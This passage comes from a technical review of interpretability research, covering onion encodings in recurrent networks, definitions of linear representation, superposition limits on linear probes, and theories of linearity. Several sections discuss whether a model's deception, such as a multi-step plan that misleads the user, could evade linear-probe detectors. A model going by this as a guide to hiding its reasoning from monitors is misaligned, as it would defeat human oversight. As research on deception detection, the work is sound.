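Giving each symbol its own direction doesn't remove the problem. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that adds the vector for the first symbol at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and so on. With two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the sequence "abb" becomes (1, 0.56) and "bab" becomes (0.4, 1.16). A linear probe can't reliably tell whether the second symbol is b. For "aaa", "abb", "bab" and "bbb", the b entry is 0, 0.56, 1.16 and 1.56, and the correct answers are no, yes, no and yes, so no single cutoff separates them. The a entry adds no information, because the two entries always add up to 1.56.

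The toy model decodes the sequence one symbol at a time. For "abb", the largest entry of (1, 0.56) belongs to a, so the model outputs a. It receives this output as its next input and subtracts it at full size, leaving (0, 0.56). Now b is largest, so the model outputs b and subtracts 0.4 from b's entry, leaving (0, 0.16) and one last b. The ratio between layers has to be below 0.5 for this to work on sequences of any length. At 0.4, the later layers add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 times the size of the current layer, so they can't outweigh it. At any ratio above 0.5, a long enough run of one repeated symbol in the later layers could outweigh the current one.

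Theorists had designed codes like this by hand decades earlier. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) describes how Siegelmann and Sontag stored a stack of 0s and 1s in a single number v in 1992. Adding a bit I changes v to v/4 + I/2 + 1/4, and removing it changes v to 4v − 2I − 1. Starting from an empty stack at 0, adding a 1 gives 0.75 and then adding a 0 gives 0.4375. Removing the 0 restores 0.75. Their stack returns the latest item first, whereas the GRUs return the earliest first and learned their code through ordinary training.

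Numerical precision limits how many layers fit. In the toy model, the ninth symbol has a weight of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase the ninth symbol from a single entry. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs still learn onions easily in this format, possibly because many entries hold redundant copies and their rounding errors average out.

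### Which probes can read an onion

For the networks whose hidden state had 64 entries, the researchers then trained five probes to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state. A linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, predicted all the symbols at once. Two new GRUs produced the sequence step by step, one receiving its own outputs and the other not. The fifth, an "onion probe", used a small nonlinear classifier to identify the symbol with the largest magnitude, subtracted that symbol's vector at the scale for its position, and repeated this for the next symbol.

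For comparison, the researchers applied the same probes to networks of the same size they had trained to do the task without receiving their own outputs as input.

| Probe | Networks trained with output feedback | Networks trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without its own outputs | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GRU with its own outputs | 0.98 | 1.00 |

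Two probes that removed each symbol after reading it recovered almost the entire sequence from the hidden state, so the information must be there. The linear probe and the MLP recovered almost nothing. Checking a linear probe with a nonlinear one is therefore not always enough, including in work on deception, because both can miss information that the network uses.

The scoring appears to count only complete sequences, so a probe that decoded the first symbol and missed the rest would score close to zero. The low scores therefore don't mean that every symbol was impossible to decode. The first symbol is easy to decode in the toy examples, and the same may be true of the GRUs.

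The experiment does not establish Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion. A deep enough MLP could read and subtract once in each group of layers, and even the GRU without feedback got a quarter of the sequences right. The experiment shows only that ordinary training did not find such a solution for the MLP, even with labelled examples of the information it was supposed to extract.

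### Why small networks learn this code

Csordás and colleagues offer two causes, one of which is a lack of dimensions. A network that gives each symbol a different direction at each position needs 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives the figure as 300), and the small networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion encoding needs only 30 directions, one per symbol, with nine magnitudes along each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same count for a general recurrent network: to keep d features available for τ steps, it must track d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age.

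The usable space may be even smaller than the number of dimensions. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) measured how many independent directions of past input affect the hidden state of simple recurrent networks. This number cannot exceed the size of the state, and in networks with 200 entries it levelled off well below 200 because inputs from different steps tended to affect the state in similar directions. To address this, they gave every time step its own block of the state, much as the largest GRUs do for each position. The network could then repeat ten symbols after a delay of 250 steps, but its state had to grow with the length of the sequence. Dobson and Ragni have not yet tested how gates like those of a GRU affect these results.

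Having few dimensions is not enough to produce an onion encoding. The comparison networks, which had 64 dimensions and no feedback, still solved the task, and they appear to have used a linear code, since edits to subspaces for pairs of symbols succeeded 95% of the time, against 41% for onion edits. A linear code can use more than 64 directions in 64 dimensions because directions don't have to be at right angles to be distinguishable. At 48 dimensions, the networks without feedback did noticeably worse at the task, while those with feedback still reached 95%.

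The second cause is therefore the way the network reads its memory. The repeat task asks for the symbols in order, and feedback indicates which symbol to remove next. An onion is an efficient code for this task but would be a poor one for most others, because the network must read the first four symbols to reach the fifth, and subtracting a wrong symbol early would leave an error larger than all the layers beneath it. Csordás and colleagues accept that onions suit recall in forward or reverse order and can't serve as a general memory.

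Some recurrent networks recall sequences in other nonlinear ways. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes a network that had to remember two inputs and output them in turn. Its activity lay on a doughnut-shaped surface that warped during recall.

### A spiral in a network trained on words

The most direct follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), studied an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network. Other researchers had trained it to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The network's memory consists of two vectors of 128 numbers each. Real words are a harder test of the idea than random symbols, because some phonemes often follow one another and others never do.

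Momeni and colleagues measured how much each new phoneme changed the network's state. The change shrank from the first position onwards, as in an onion encoding. But a pure onion encoding would also add the same phoneme in the same direction at every position. In this network, the directions for the same phoneme were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

They therefore proposed a "spiral", in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle at each step. To test it, they swapped one phoneme for another inside the network and checked whether the network pronounced the intended word. When the intended word was invented, the spiral edit succeeded 72% of the time and the original onion formula 63%. Edits that assigned each position its own subspace never succeeded. The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the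 sizes of successive layers are too close to tell the positions apart reliably.

The evidence for rotation depends on the formula. Adding rotation to a formula with pure decay raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. Momeni and colleagues studied one trained network of one size, so it is unclear how common spirals are. A linear probe should recover more information about position from a spiral than from a pure onion, because direction carries part of that information in a spiral.

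The researchers also looked for the same pattern in people. In recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex, activity changed less for phonemes later in a word, even after the researchers accounted for how predictable each phoneme was. This result fits either code, and the recordings contained too few repetitions of the same phoneme to test for rotation.

### Transformers and state-space models

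Csordás and colleagues suspected that onion encodings could also arise in transformers, but they did not test any transformers. They argued that a large language model also needs to save space because it has far more features than dimensions. But a transformer has much less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because its attention mechanism can use the activations of all earlier tokens, while a GRU must carry everything forward in its hidden state. The larger GRUs stopped using onion encodings once they had enough dimensions, which also suggests that these encodings are a solution to limited space in the hidden state.

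Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this step discards information which later layers can't recover from its output. Normalisation would erase a code that used only the overall length of a vector, but this may not rule out every use of magnitude.

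An onion, however, depends on the relative sizes of its layers, which normalisation preserves. RMSNorm, a form of normalisation, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Before any learned weights are applied, it turns (1, 0.4) into about (1.31, 0.53). It turns (10, 4) into the same vector, so the overall size is lost, but the second entry is still 0.4 times the first. If the network removed the first layer, normalisation would enlarge (0, 0.4) to about (0, 1.41) and make the next symbol easier to read. The onion probe itself included a layer normalisation step, which the researchers kept because it made training much faster.

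Normalisation also does not remove every trace of overall size inside a transformer. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the effect of the addition depends on its size relative to the total. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a transformer that had learned to ignore the scale of its inputs, partly by making its attention outputs larger than the vectors already in the stream.

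Some studies have found that transformers use magnitude in other ways. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either changed the length of a small language model's activations or rotated them, moving them the same distance in each case. At a moderate distance, changing the length reduced the accuracy of the model, Pythia-410M, on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9%. Rotation did far more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The pattern was different in models with RMSNorm. The experiment changed the length of the whole activation and did not test for onion-like layers of different sizes within it.

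Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied single neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama and found that one neuron often responds to several topics, each tending to produce values in its own range. Suppressing a neuron only within one topic's range did less damage to other topics than switching the neuron off. This is a kind of magnitude code, because a single threshold on one neuron can't isolate a range in the middle. But a linear probe combines thousands of entries and may find the topic elsewhere, and unlike in an onion encoding, the topic can be read without first removing anything else.

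The closest test for position concerns transformers without positional encodings, which normally provide each token's position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) proposed that the size of attention outputs could supply this information, because each token's output averages over all the tokens so far, and averages over more tokens tend to be smaller. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, confirmed that sizes tend to fall with position in untrained models. After training, the order was much less reliable, and in one example it was reversed in the last layer. The similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors generally indicated position better. Even a reliable size signal would mark only a single token's position, whereas an onion stores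 a whole sequence.

What researchers have found so far in state-space models looks more linear, although these models seem a likelier place to find onions because they also compress their input into a state of fixed size. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied how Mamba, a widely used state-space model, recalls the value paired with a given key, such as 3 for B after seeing "A 6, B 3, C 7". They found that the state holds a compressed sum of all the pairs. Multiplying the state by a key retrieves the matching value, with some interference from the others, so the model can recall any pair without first removing the earlier ones. The task probably encourages this, since its questions come in no fixed order.

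Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examined Mamba models trained on ordinary text. They translated the recurrent state into words using a fixed linear map calculated from the state's average effect on the model's later activations. On prompts containing a list of 80 words, the map could still recover some earlier words from the state later in the list. Such a map could read only the outermost layer of a pure onion. Their results don't rule out onions elsewhere in these models, because a linear method can find only what is linearly readable.

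## Three meanings of "linear" and which one each counterexample refutes

Researchers use "linear" for at least three claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is one-dimensional, so a single direction can represent it. The second is that it is mathematically linear, meaning features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The third is that a linear probe can decode it. The circle of weekdays refutes only one-dimensionality. The onion code refutes the scaling half of mathematical linearity and also linear decodability, which a deception detector needs.

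The original formula, activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, does not distinguish between the first two claims. Chris Olah, who helped write it, separated them in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic. Olah had realized from the circular features that the earlier wording was confusing.

### One-dimensionality

A feature is one-dimensional if its contribution to the activation is always xW, where W is a fixed vector and x is a number that depends on the input. The French feature in the earlier example has this form.

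A feature can be one-dimensional without behaving linearly. Suppose a network stored Monday as a vector W, Tuesday as 2W, and so on up to 7W for Sunday. All the days lie on one line, but tripling Monday's vector gives Wednesday, not a stronger Monday. The same code would behave linearly for the feature "number of days since Sunday", so whether it counts as linear depends on which feature the researcher means. A linear probe could pick out Sunday with a threshold at 6.5 but could not pick out Wednesday, because other days lie on both sides of it.

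### Mathematical linearity

Olah calls a feature's representation "linear" only if it meets two conditions. Under "composition as addition", if one feature contributes the vector u and another contributes v, the two together contribute u + v. Under "intensity as scaling", doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution, and lengthening or shortening the contribution changes only the strength. Neither condition limits how many dimensions a feature can have.

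A circle can meet both. Each day has its own ray from the centre of the circle. Moving along the ray makes the representation of that day stronger or weaker, and only a change of angle changes which day is represented. The measurements described earlier fit this fairly well. Distance from the centre varied with the feature's strength, and the preceding words shifted all seven days together, as simple addition would.

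Olah considers mathematical linearity, the claim that features add and scale, much more important than the claim that each feature has one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need little change, and the work might even get easier. A researcher who wants to detect one fixed property, such as "it is Monday", can still follow a single ray. But if features do not add and scale, Olah writes, "it's back to the drawing board", and basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights, are open again.

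The weights show what is at stake. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation, and if features add, that sum splits into separate parts:

w·h = x₁(w·W₁) + x₂(w·W₂) + …

A researcher can therefore calculate how strongly French excites the neuron from w·W₁ alone, whatever else the text contains. If features did not add, the effect of French could depend on every other feature present, and the weights would have no fixed meaning.

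Engels and colleagues accept this distinction when they describe their circles as linear in the sense of lying in a plane. They dispute the claim that features lie along lines. Their replacement hypothesis still treats an activation as a sum of features, but lets each feature have several dimensions.

Csordás and colleagues targeted the part that Olah had called more important, and quoted the "drawing board" passage to explain why a counterexample would matter. Their onion code preserves addition but not scaling. The stored vector is still roughly a sum of the symbols' vectors at different sizes. But in the toy version, the symbol b contributes (0, 1) in first position and (0, 0.4) in second position, so shrinking its vector moves b to a later position, whereas linear scaling would only make b weaker.

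A defender of linearity could treat "b in first position" and "b in second position" as separate features, each either present or absent. The activation is then exactly a sum of features multiplied by vectors, as the original formula requires. But a linear probe can't decode both features separately, because their vectors point the same way and differ only in length. Any probe that responds to b in second position responds two and a half times as strongly to b in first position.

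### Linear decodability

A feature is linearly decodable on a set of inputs if a linear probe, with some choice of weights and threshold, gives the right answer on them with small error. The definition concerns only whether the probe succeeds, not how the network built the activation. Olah considered adding a similar condition to the definition of a linear representation, but was unsure how to state it or whether it belonged there.

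A property can be decodable in a network that does not add features. Suppose a network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape:

- red square: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- red circle: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- green square: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- green circle: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 identify red perfectly, but nothing in the code corresponds to red itself. If the activation were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, changing red to green would alter it by the same vector for squares and circles. Here, the two changes affect different entries. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, uses a similar case to warn that a probe can predict "red" where the network has no "red" feature.

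The difference matters when the probe is used on new kinds of input. The difference-of-averages probe has weights (0, 1, 0, −1) when trained only on circles, and it scores both red and green squares zero. If the network had represented each object by adding separate color and shape vectors, the same training would have produced a probe that also worked on squares. *Beyond Decodability* reports a related problem in real vision models trained from scratch, which often had linearly decodable features without additive structure and failed on new combinations of familiar parts. Additive structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse.

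| Claim | Circle of weekdays | Onion code |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Fails | Holds for each symbol |
| Features add | Can hold | Holds approximately |
| Scaling changes only intensity | Can hold | Fails, because size marks position |
| Linearly decodable | Holds for single days and runs of adjacent days | Holds reliably only for the largest item |

The circle's entry for decodability covers only what a probe can do within the circle's plane. Olah suspects that other dimensions can matter a lot. Neighbouring points on a circle have nearly parallel vectors, so a model that has to distinguish them may bend the circle into extra dimensions. What looks like noise around the circle may therefore be part of the representation.

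### Why addition does not guarantee decodability

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues showed that this does not follow, because a network can pack features so tightly that linear probes cannot recover their sum, even though it is recoverable in principle.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the smallest example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The features' contributions to h add together and scale with the features' values. However rare the features are, a linear estimate of f₁ from h can explain at most half of the variance in f₁. A decoder that replaces negative values of h with zero explains about 99% when p is 0.01.

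That example is less of a problem for a detector, which only has to report whether a feature is present. A threshold at 0.5 correctly reports whether f₁ is present except when both features are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. With many features, however, yes-or-no detection becomes difficult too.

Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active on any one input. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions the activation needs for the features to be recoverable. If the decoder can use any method, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by a classical result from signal processing. If a linear probe has to recover each feature, whichever k features are active, about k² log m are enough, and Garg and colleagues proved that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. (All three figures leave out constant factors, which for the linear probes depend on the permitted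 error.) Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions required when any decoder is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when the probes must be linear.

The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose vector overlaps with the probe's weights. In the worst case, all k errors have the same sign, so each overlap must be below ε/k to keep the total error below a limit ε. Random vectors in d dimensions have typical overlaps of about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k²/ε².

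Garg and colleagues showed that no cleverer arrangement avoids this, using a theorem about matrices with small off-diagonal entries. The theorem implies that if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then shows that some probe must interfere with at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the probe's score in the same direction, so an input containing those k makes the probe fail. The same minimum d applies to yes-or-no features with a threshold, and passing the probe's output through an increasing function does not lower it.

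This guarantee covers the worst case, but most inputs are easier. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculated how many dimensions a probe needs to succeed on a typical input. When the feature vectors are random, errors of opposite sign mostly cancel, so about k log m dimensions are enough for any given combination of features with high probability.

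The gap is large at realistic sizes. Suppose there are a million features, 20 of them active, and the permitted error is 0.5, which is just enough to tell 0 from 1. By Vompa's formula, about 3,100 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance of decoding every feature correctly on a given combination, if there is no noise. With the random construction that Garg and colleagues use, about 103,000 are enough for the same chance of covering every combination. A large language model has thousands of dimensions per activation, so it could meet the typical-case figure but not the worst-case one. Fewer dimensions might also work in either case, and both figures assume random vectors, whereas related features in a real model often have similar directions.

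The bounds apply when probes must recover all m features, so neither result shows that deception in particular is hard to decode. A model could keep a single important feature free of interference by reserving one dimension for it. But the bounds do show that a model can add its features without a linear probe being able to find every feature on every input. The probe would fail on unusual combinations of features, which a test set of ordinary examples could easily miss.

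A model is also not limited to linear decoding. Vompa notes that transformers can in theory decode features iteratively, so they could use features packed too densely for a linear probe. One iterative method, matching pursuit, finds the strongest feature, subtracts it and repeats, which is also how a network decodes an onion representation. Vompa found that this kind of subtraction suits language-model activations, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. The strongest features can hide weaker ones in both onion representations and language-model activations, though in the latter a feature's size need not mark its position.

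### Decodability and causal use

None of this shows whether the model uses what a probe finds, because a probe will also detect information that no later step uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, points out that an activation can contain such information, left over from earlier processing.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between causality and decodability in both directions within one network. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image, which it did perfectly. The network has one token for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token from which it produces its answer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the count from different tokens, and copied token activations from one image to another to see whether the answer changed.

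| Token and layers | Can a linear probe find the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the middle-layer experiment, the researchers replaced the patch for a square in a one-shape image with the patch for the same square from a two-shape image. The network then answered "two", although the image still showed one shape.

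These results are better evidence that a probe can find information the model doesn't use than that a model can use information a probe can't find. Copying a token copies everything in it, not only the count, and in images with more shapes the copied patches often failed to restore the full count. The probes also seem to have been trained on only about 750 images, with 768 numbers per activation, so some of their weak results may be due to too little data. The onion networks are a clearer example of a model using information that a linear probe cannot find.

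The same caution applies to probes for truth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements into smaller features, then switched off different groups of these features and observed the model's behaviour. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones the model relied on, and the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify those.

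Researchers sometimes try to close this gap by adding the probe's weights to the activation to see whether the behaviour changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. A steering vector changes the activation, while a probe measures it. If a researcher doubled the scale of one entry of the activation, the matching entry of a steering vector would have to double to keep the same effect, but the matching entry of the probe would have to halve to keep the same reading.

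For example, suppose two features overlap, with "cat" having the vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) measures "cat" exactly, because it scores 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second. But adding (1, −1) to the activation adds twice the "cat" vector and subtracts the "happy" vector, so the text becomes more about cats and less happy. Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's probe and its vector can be almost at right angles. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* argues that the two coincide if angles are measured in a suitable way, but the ordinary way is generally not suitable.

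### The meaning a deception detector needs

A deception detector needs deception to be linearly decodable on the inputs it will receive in use, but not to be one-dimensional. If a model's states lay on a circle and the deceptive ones formed a continuous arc, a single linear boundary would separate them from the rest. A linear probe would fail only if honest and deceptive states alternated around the circle and no other dimension in the model distinguished them.

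A detector also doesn't strictly need features to add, since the probe for "red" worked without that. But its developer has to train it on known lies and use it on unknown ones, told about other subjects and for other reasons. Additive structure would help explain why a probe that works on the known lies should work on the unknown ones. Causal use would help too. If a model cannot deceive without using certain information, that information has to be present whenever it deceives, whereas information it doesn't use could disappear while the deception continued.

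The onion code is therefore the more serious counterexample for a detector. If a model held a plan of several steps in such a code, and the third step was to mislead the user, a linear probe would mostly respond to the first step and could miss the third. Researchers have found onion codes only in small recurrent networks, so we don't know whether detectors for language models have this fault.

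## Reasons to expect some concepts to be linear and others not

The restricted claim would be better supported if a theory predicted which concepts a network represents linearly without relying on the known counterexamples. Researchers have traced linear representations to four causes: how a language model picks the next word, the statistics of which words appear together, the frequency of those pairings, and the benefit of tracking whether a text is true. For a deception detector, it matters whether each explanation extends to a model's own deception or covers only the text a model reads, and whether it rules out nonlinear codes caused by limited space, such as the onion code.

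### Softmax and concepts with two values

A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The score is the dot product of λ(x), the last layer's activation for the text x so far, and γ(y), a fixed vector for the candidate token y. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with a sum over all tokens y′ in the denominator:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

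Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this formula to connect concepts to linear probes. They describe a concept by pairs of words that differ in that respect alone, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

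The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it is a linear probe. If γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other gender differences point in the same direction, the same weights measure gender for every pair, up to a positive factor.

Park and colleagues used LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, to check the assumption that the differences point the same way. For 26 of 27 concepts, including gender, tense and translation from English to French, the differences lined up with a common direction far better than differences between random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

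Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, gave two reasons why the differences should be parallel. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each token has one combination of values, and each context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

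The first reason concerns contexts that don't determine whether the next word is male or female. Suppose a trained model gives the same odds of male to female in all such contexts, whatever the word's other properties. This holds when the concepts are independent of one another. By the formula above, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) then have the same dot product with the activation for each of these contexts, so the two vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to all those activations.

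The second reason concerns contexts that fix the concept, such as a text that has made clear that the ruler is a woman. The probability of "king" should then be almost zero, so λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) has to keep growing during training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore turns the difference towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and is the same for every word pair, so the differences align. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical directions, even though the concepts were not independent.

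If this explanation is right, linearity depends more on what a model has learned to predict than on its architecture. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes a theorem that supports this view. Under certain conditions, a linear property that holds in one model also holds in every other model that assigns the same probabilities to text.

Deception fits this explanation badly. Park and colleagues assume that the next word reveals the concept's value, but no two words differ only in whether the speaker is deceiving someone. "Rome" is true after "The capital of Italy is" and false after "The capital of France is", and whether the false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists the need for single-token pairs among the method's restrictions. *The Geometry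 of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts, but these were still properties of words.

The derivations also apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, because the softmax formula uses only that layer's activation directly. Yet probes and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Something else must explain the linear structure in the middle layers.

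These results also don't rule out that limited space can cause a nonlinear code. Jiang's team still found reasonably linear representations when they gave the model fewer dimensions than concepts. But their simulated model only looked up a vector for each context, unlike the small recurrent networks, which had to carry a whole sequence in one hidden state.

The softmax formula makes the log-odds of "Tuesday" against "Monday" linear in the last activation, just as it does for gender. But no single vector can stand for "one day later". If each step forward added the same vector v, seven steps from Monday would add 7v and lead back to Monday, so v would have to be zero. A concept with two values avoids this problem because it has only one step.

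### Co-occurrence and the shape of a concept

Word embeddings allow a more precise prediction because they depend only on how often words appear near each other. The dot product of two words' vectors approximates log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. This value is positive if the words occur together more often than by chance and negative if they do so less often.

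*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* starts from the finding that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and February, for example, occur together about as often as November and December. A simpler case with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the dot product of two seasons' vectors is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter meet these conditions, and they lie on a circle in calendar order.

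With more values, each row of the table of dot products has the same pattern as the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves, and each sine and cosine pair traces out a circle. How often two months occur together falls smoothly with the distance between them, so the waves that complete one cycle per year are the strongest.

For a concept with n values, the same formula places value k at the angle 2πk/n. Two values fall at 0° and 180°, which are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on a line. So a theory that has nothing to do with deception predicts a circle for weekdays and a single direction for a yes-or-no concept.

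The theory also works for less familiar concepts, such as musical chords. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends it to other kinds of symmetry. Given the chord statistics of 371 Bach chorales, the extended theory predicts that the major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones.

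Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from more general assumptions. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The representation then has the same topology as the feature, so a circle of values becomes a loop, an interval becomes a curve, and two separate values become two separate points.

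If deception comes in degrees, from slight exaggeration to complete invention, this theory predicts that those degrees lie along a curve, which need not be straight. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order. A bend in the curve can let a linear probe pick out the middle of the range, which it could not do if the curve were straight. For example, if the activation contains both a position z from 0 to 1 and its square z², the weighted sum z − z² is largest at z = 0.5.

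Any two points lie on a line, so predicting that a concept with exactly two values is linear adds almost no information by itself. For a detector to work, the difference between honest and deceptive activations must also stay much the same from one topic to another.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, show when a difference stays the same. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. The ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum. As a result, each word's vector is also a sum:

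vector = u₀ ± u₁ ± u₂ ± …

Here u₀ is common to all words, and each attribute either adds or subtracts its own vector. Changing "female" from no to yes therefore adds 2u₂ to any word's vector, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The result still holds with moderate noise and with most words removed from the vocabulary.

Deception seems unlikely to behave like one of these attributes. A word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that such vectors cannot meaningfully represent truthfulness, since a sentence like "The world is flat" contains no word that is false in itself. The predicted shapes also appear in large language models for times and places, but the theory does not explain how context changes them.

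Many words in ordinary text also support the circle of months. The circle remained when the researchers removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still indicated the time of year. Nobody has shown that deception has a comparable effect on the statistics of so many words. Even if it does, the theory would cover only deception in the training text, not deception by the model.

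When these embeddings have too few dimensions, they keep the strongest components and drop the weakest, so a weak attribute loses its direction and does not move into a nonlinear code. This result does not carry over to deep networks, which, unlike embeddings, have later layers that could unpack such a code. Modell and colleagues exclude onion codes by definition, because in their formula a feature's value affects only the direction of its vector, and the vector's length represents how strongly the feature is present.

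### How often terms appear together

Frequency in the training data may matter as well as structure. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues studied two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in 2025. They found that the models represented a relation linearly if its terms often appeared together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do. They found no linear representation for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Both relations have much the same form, linking one item to another, so structure does not readily explain the difference.

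Frequency cannot explain the circles, however, because the days of the week are very common words that often appear together. When models lack a linear representation of a rare relation, they may not have learned the relation well enough to represent it at all, so the lack does not show that they use a nonlinear one.

Applying this finding to deception requires some guesswork, because deception does not link fixed pairs of terms. If the rule extends to deception, a linear direction might depend on how often the training text makes clear that someone is deceiving someone else. Fiction and crime reports contain many examples, but a model's own deception can hardly appear in text that people wrote before the model existed, so a direction for it would be less likely under this rule. The finding is also compatible with a model that uses its limited space for common relations first, and such a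 model might encode the rest in other ways.

### Why a model might learn to track truth

The explanation most relevant to deception comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

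As evidence, they counted events in news articles that annotators had labeled certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were labeled false, and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, because in labeling schemes of this kind "certainly false" means the article presents the event as not having happened. The count therefore shows that reports of non-events cluster, not that false claims do.

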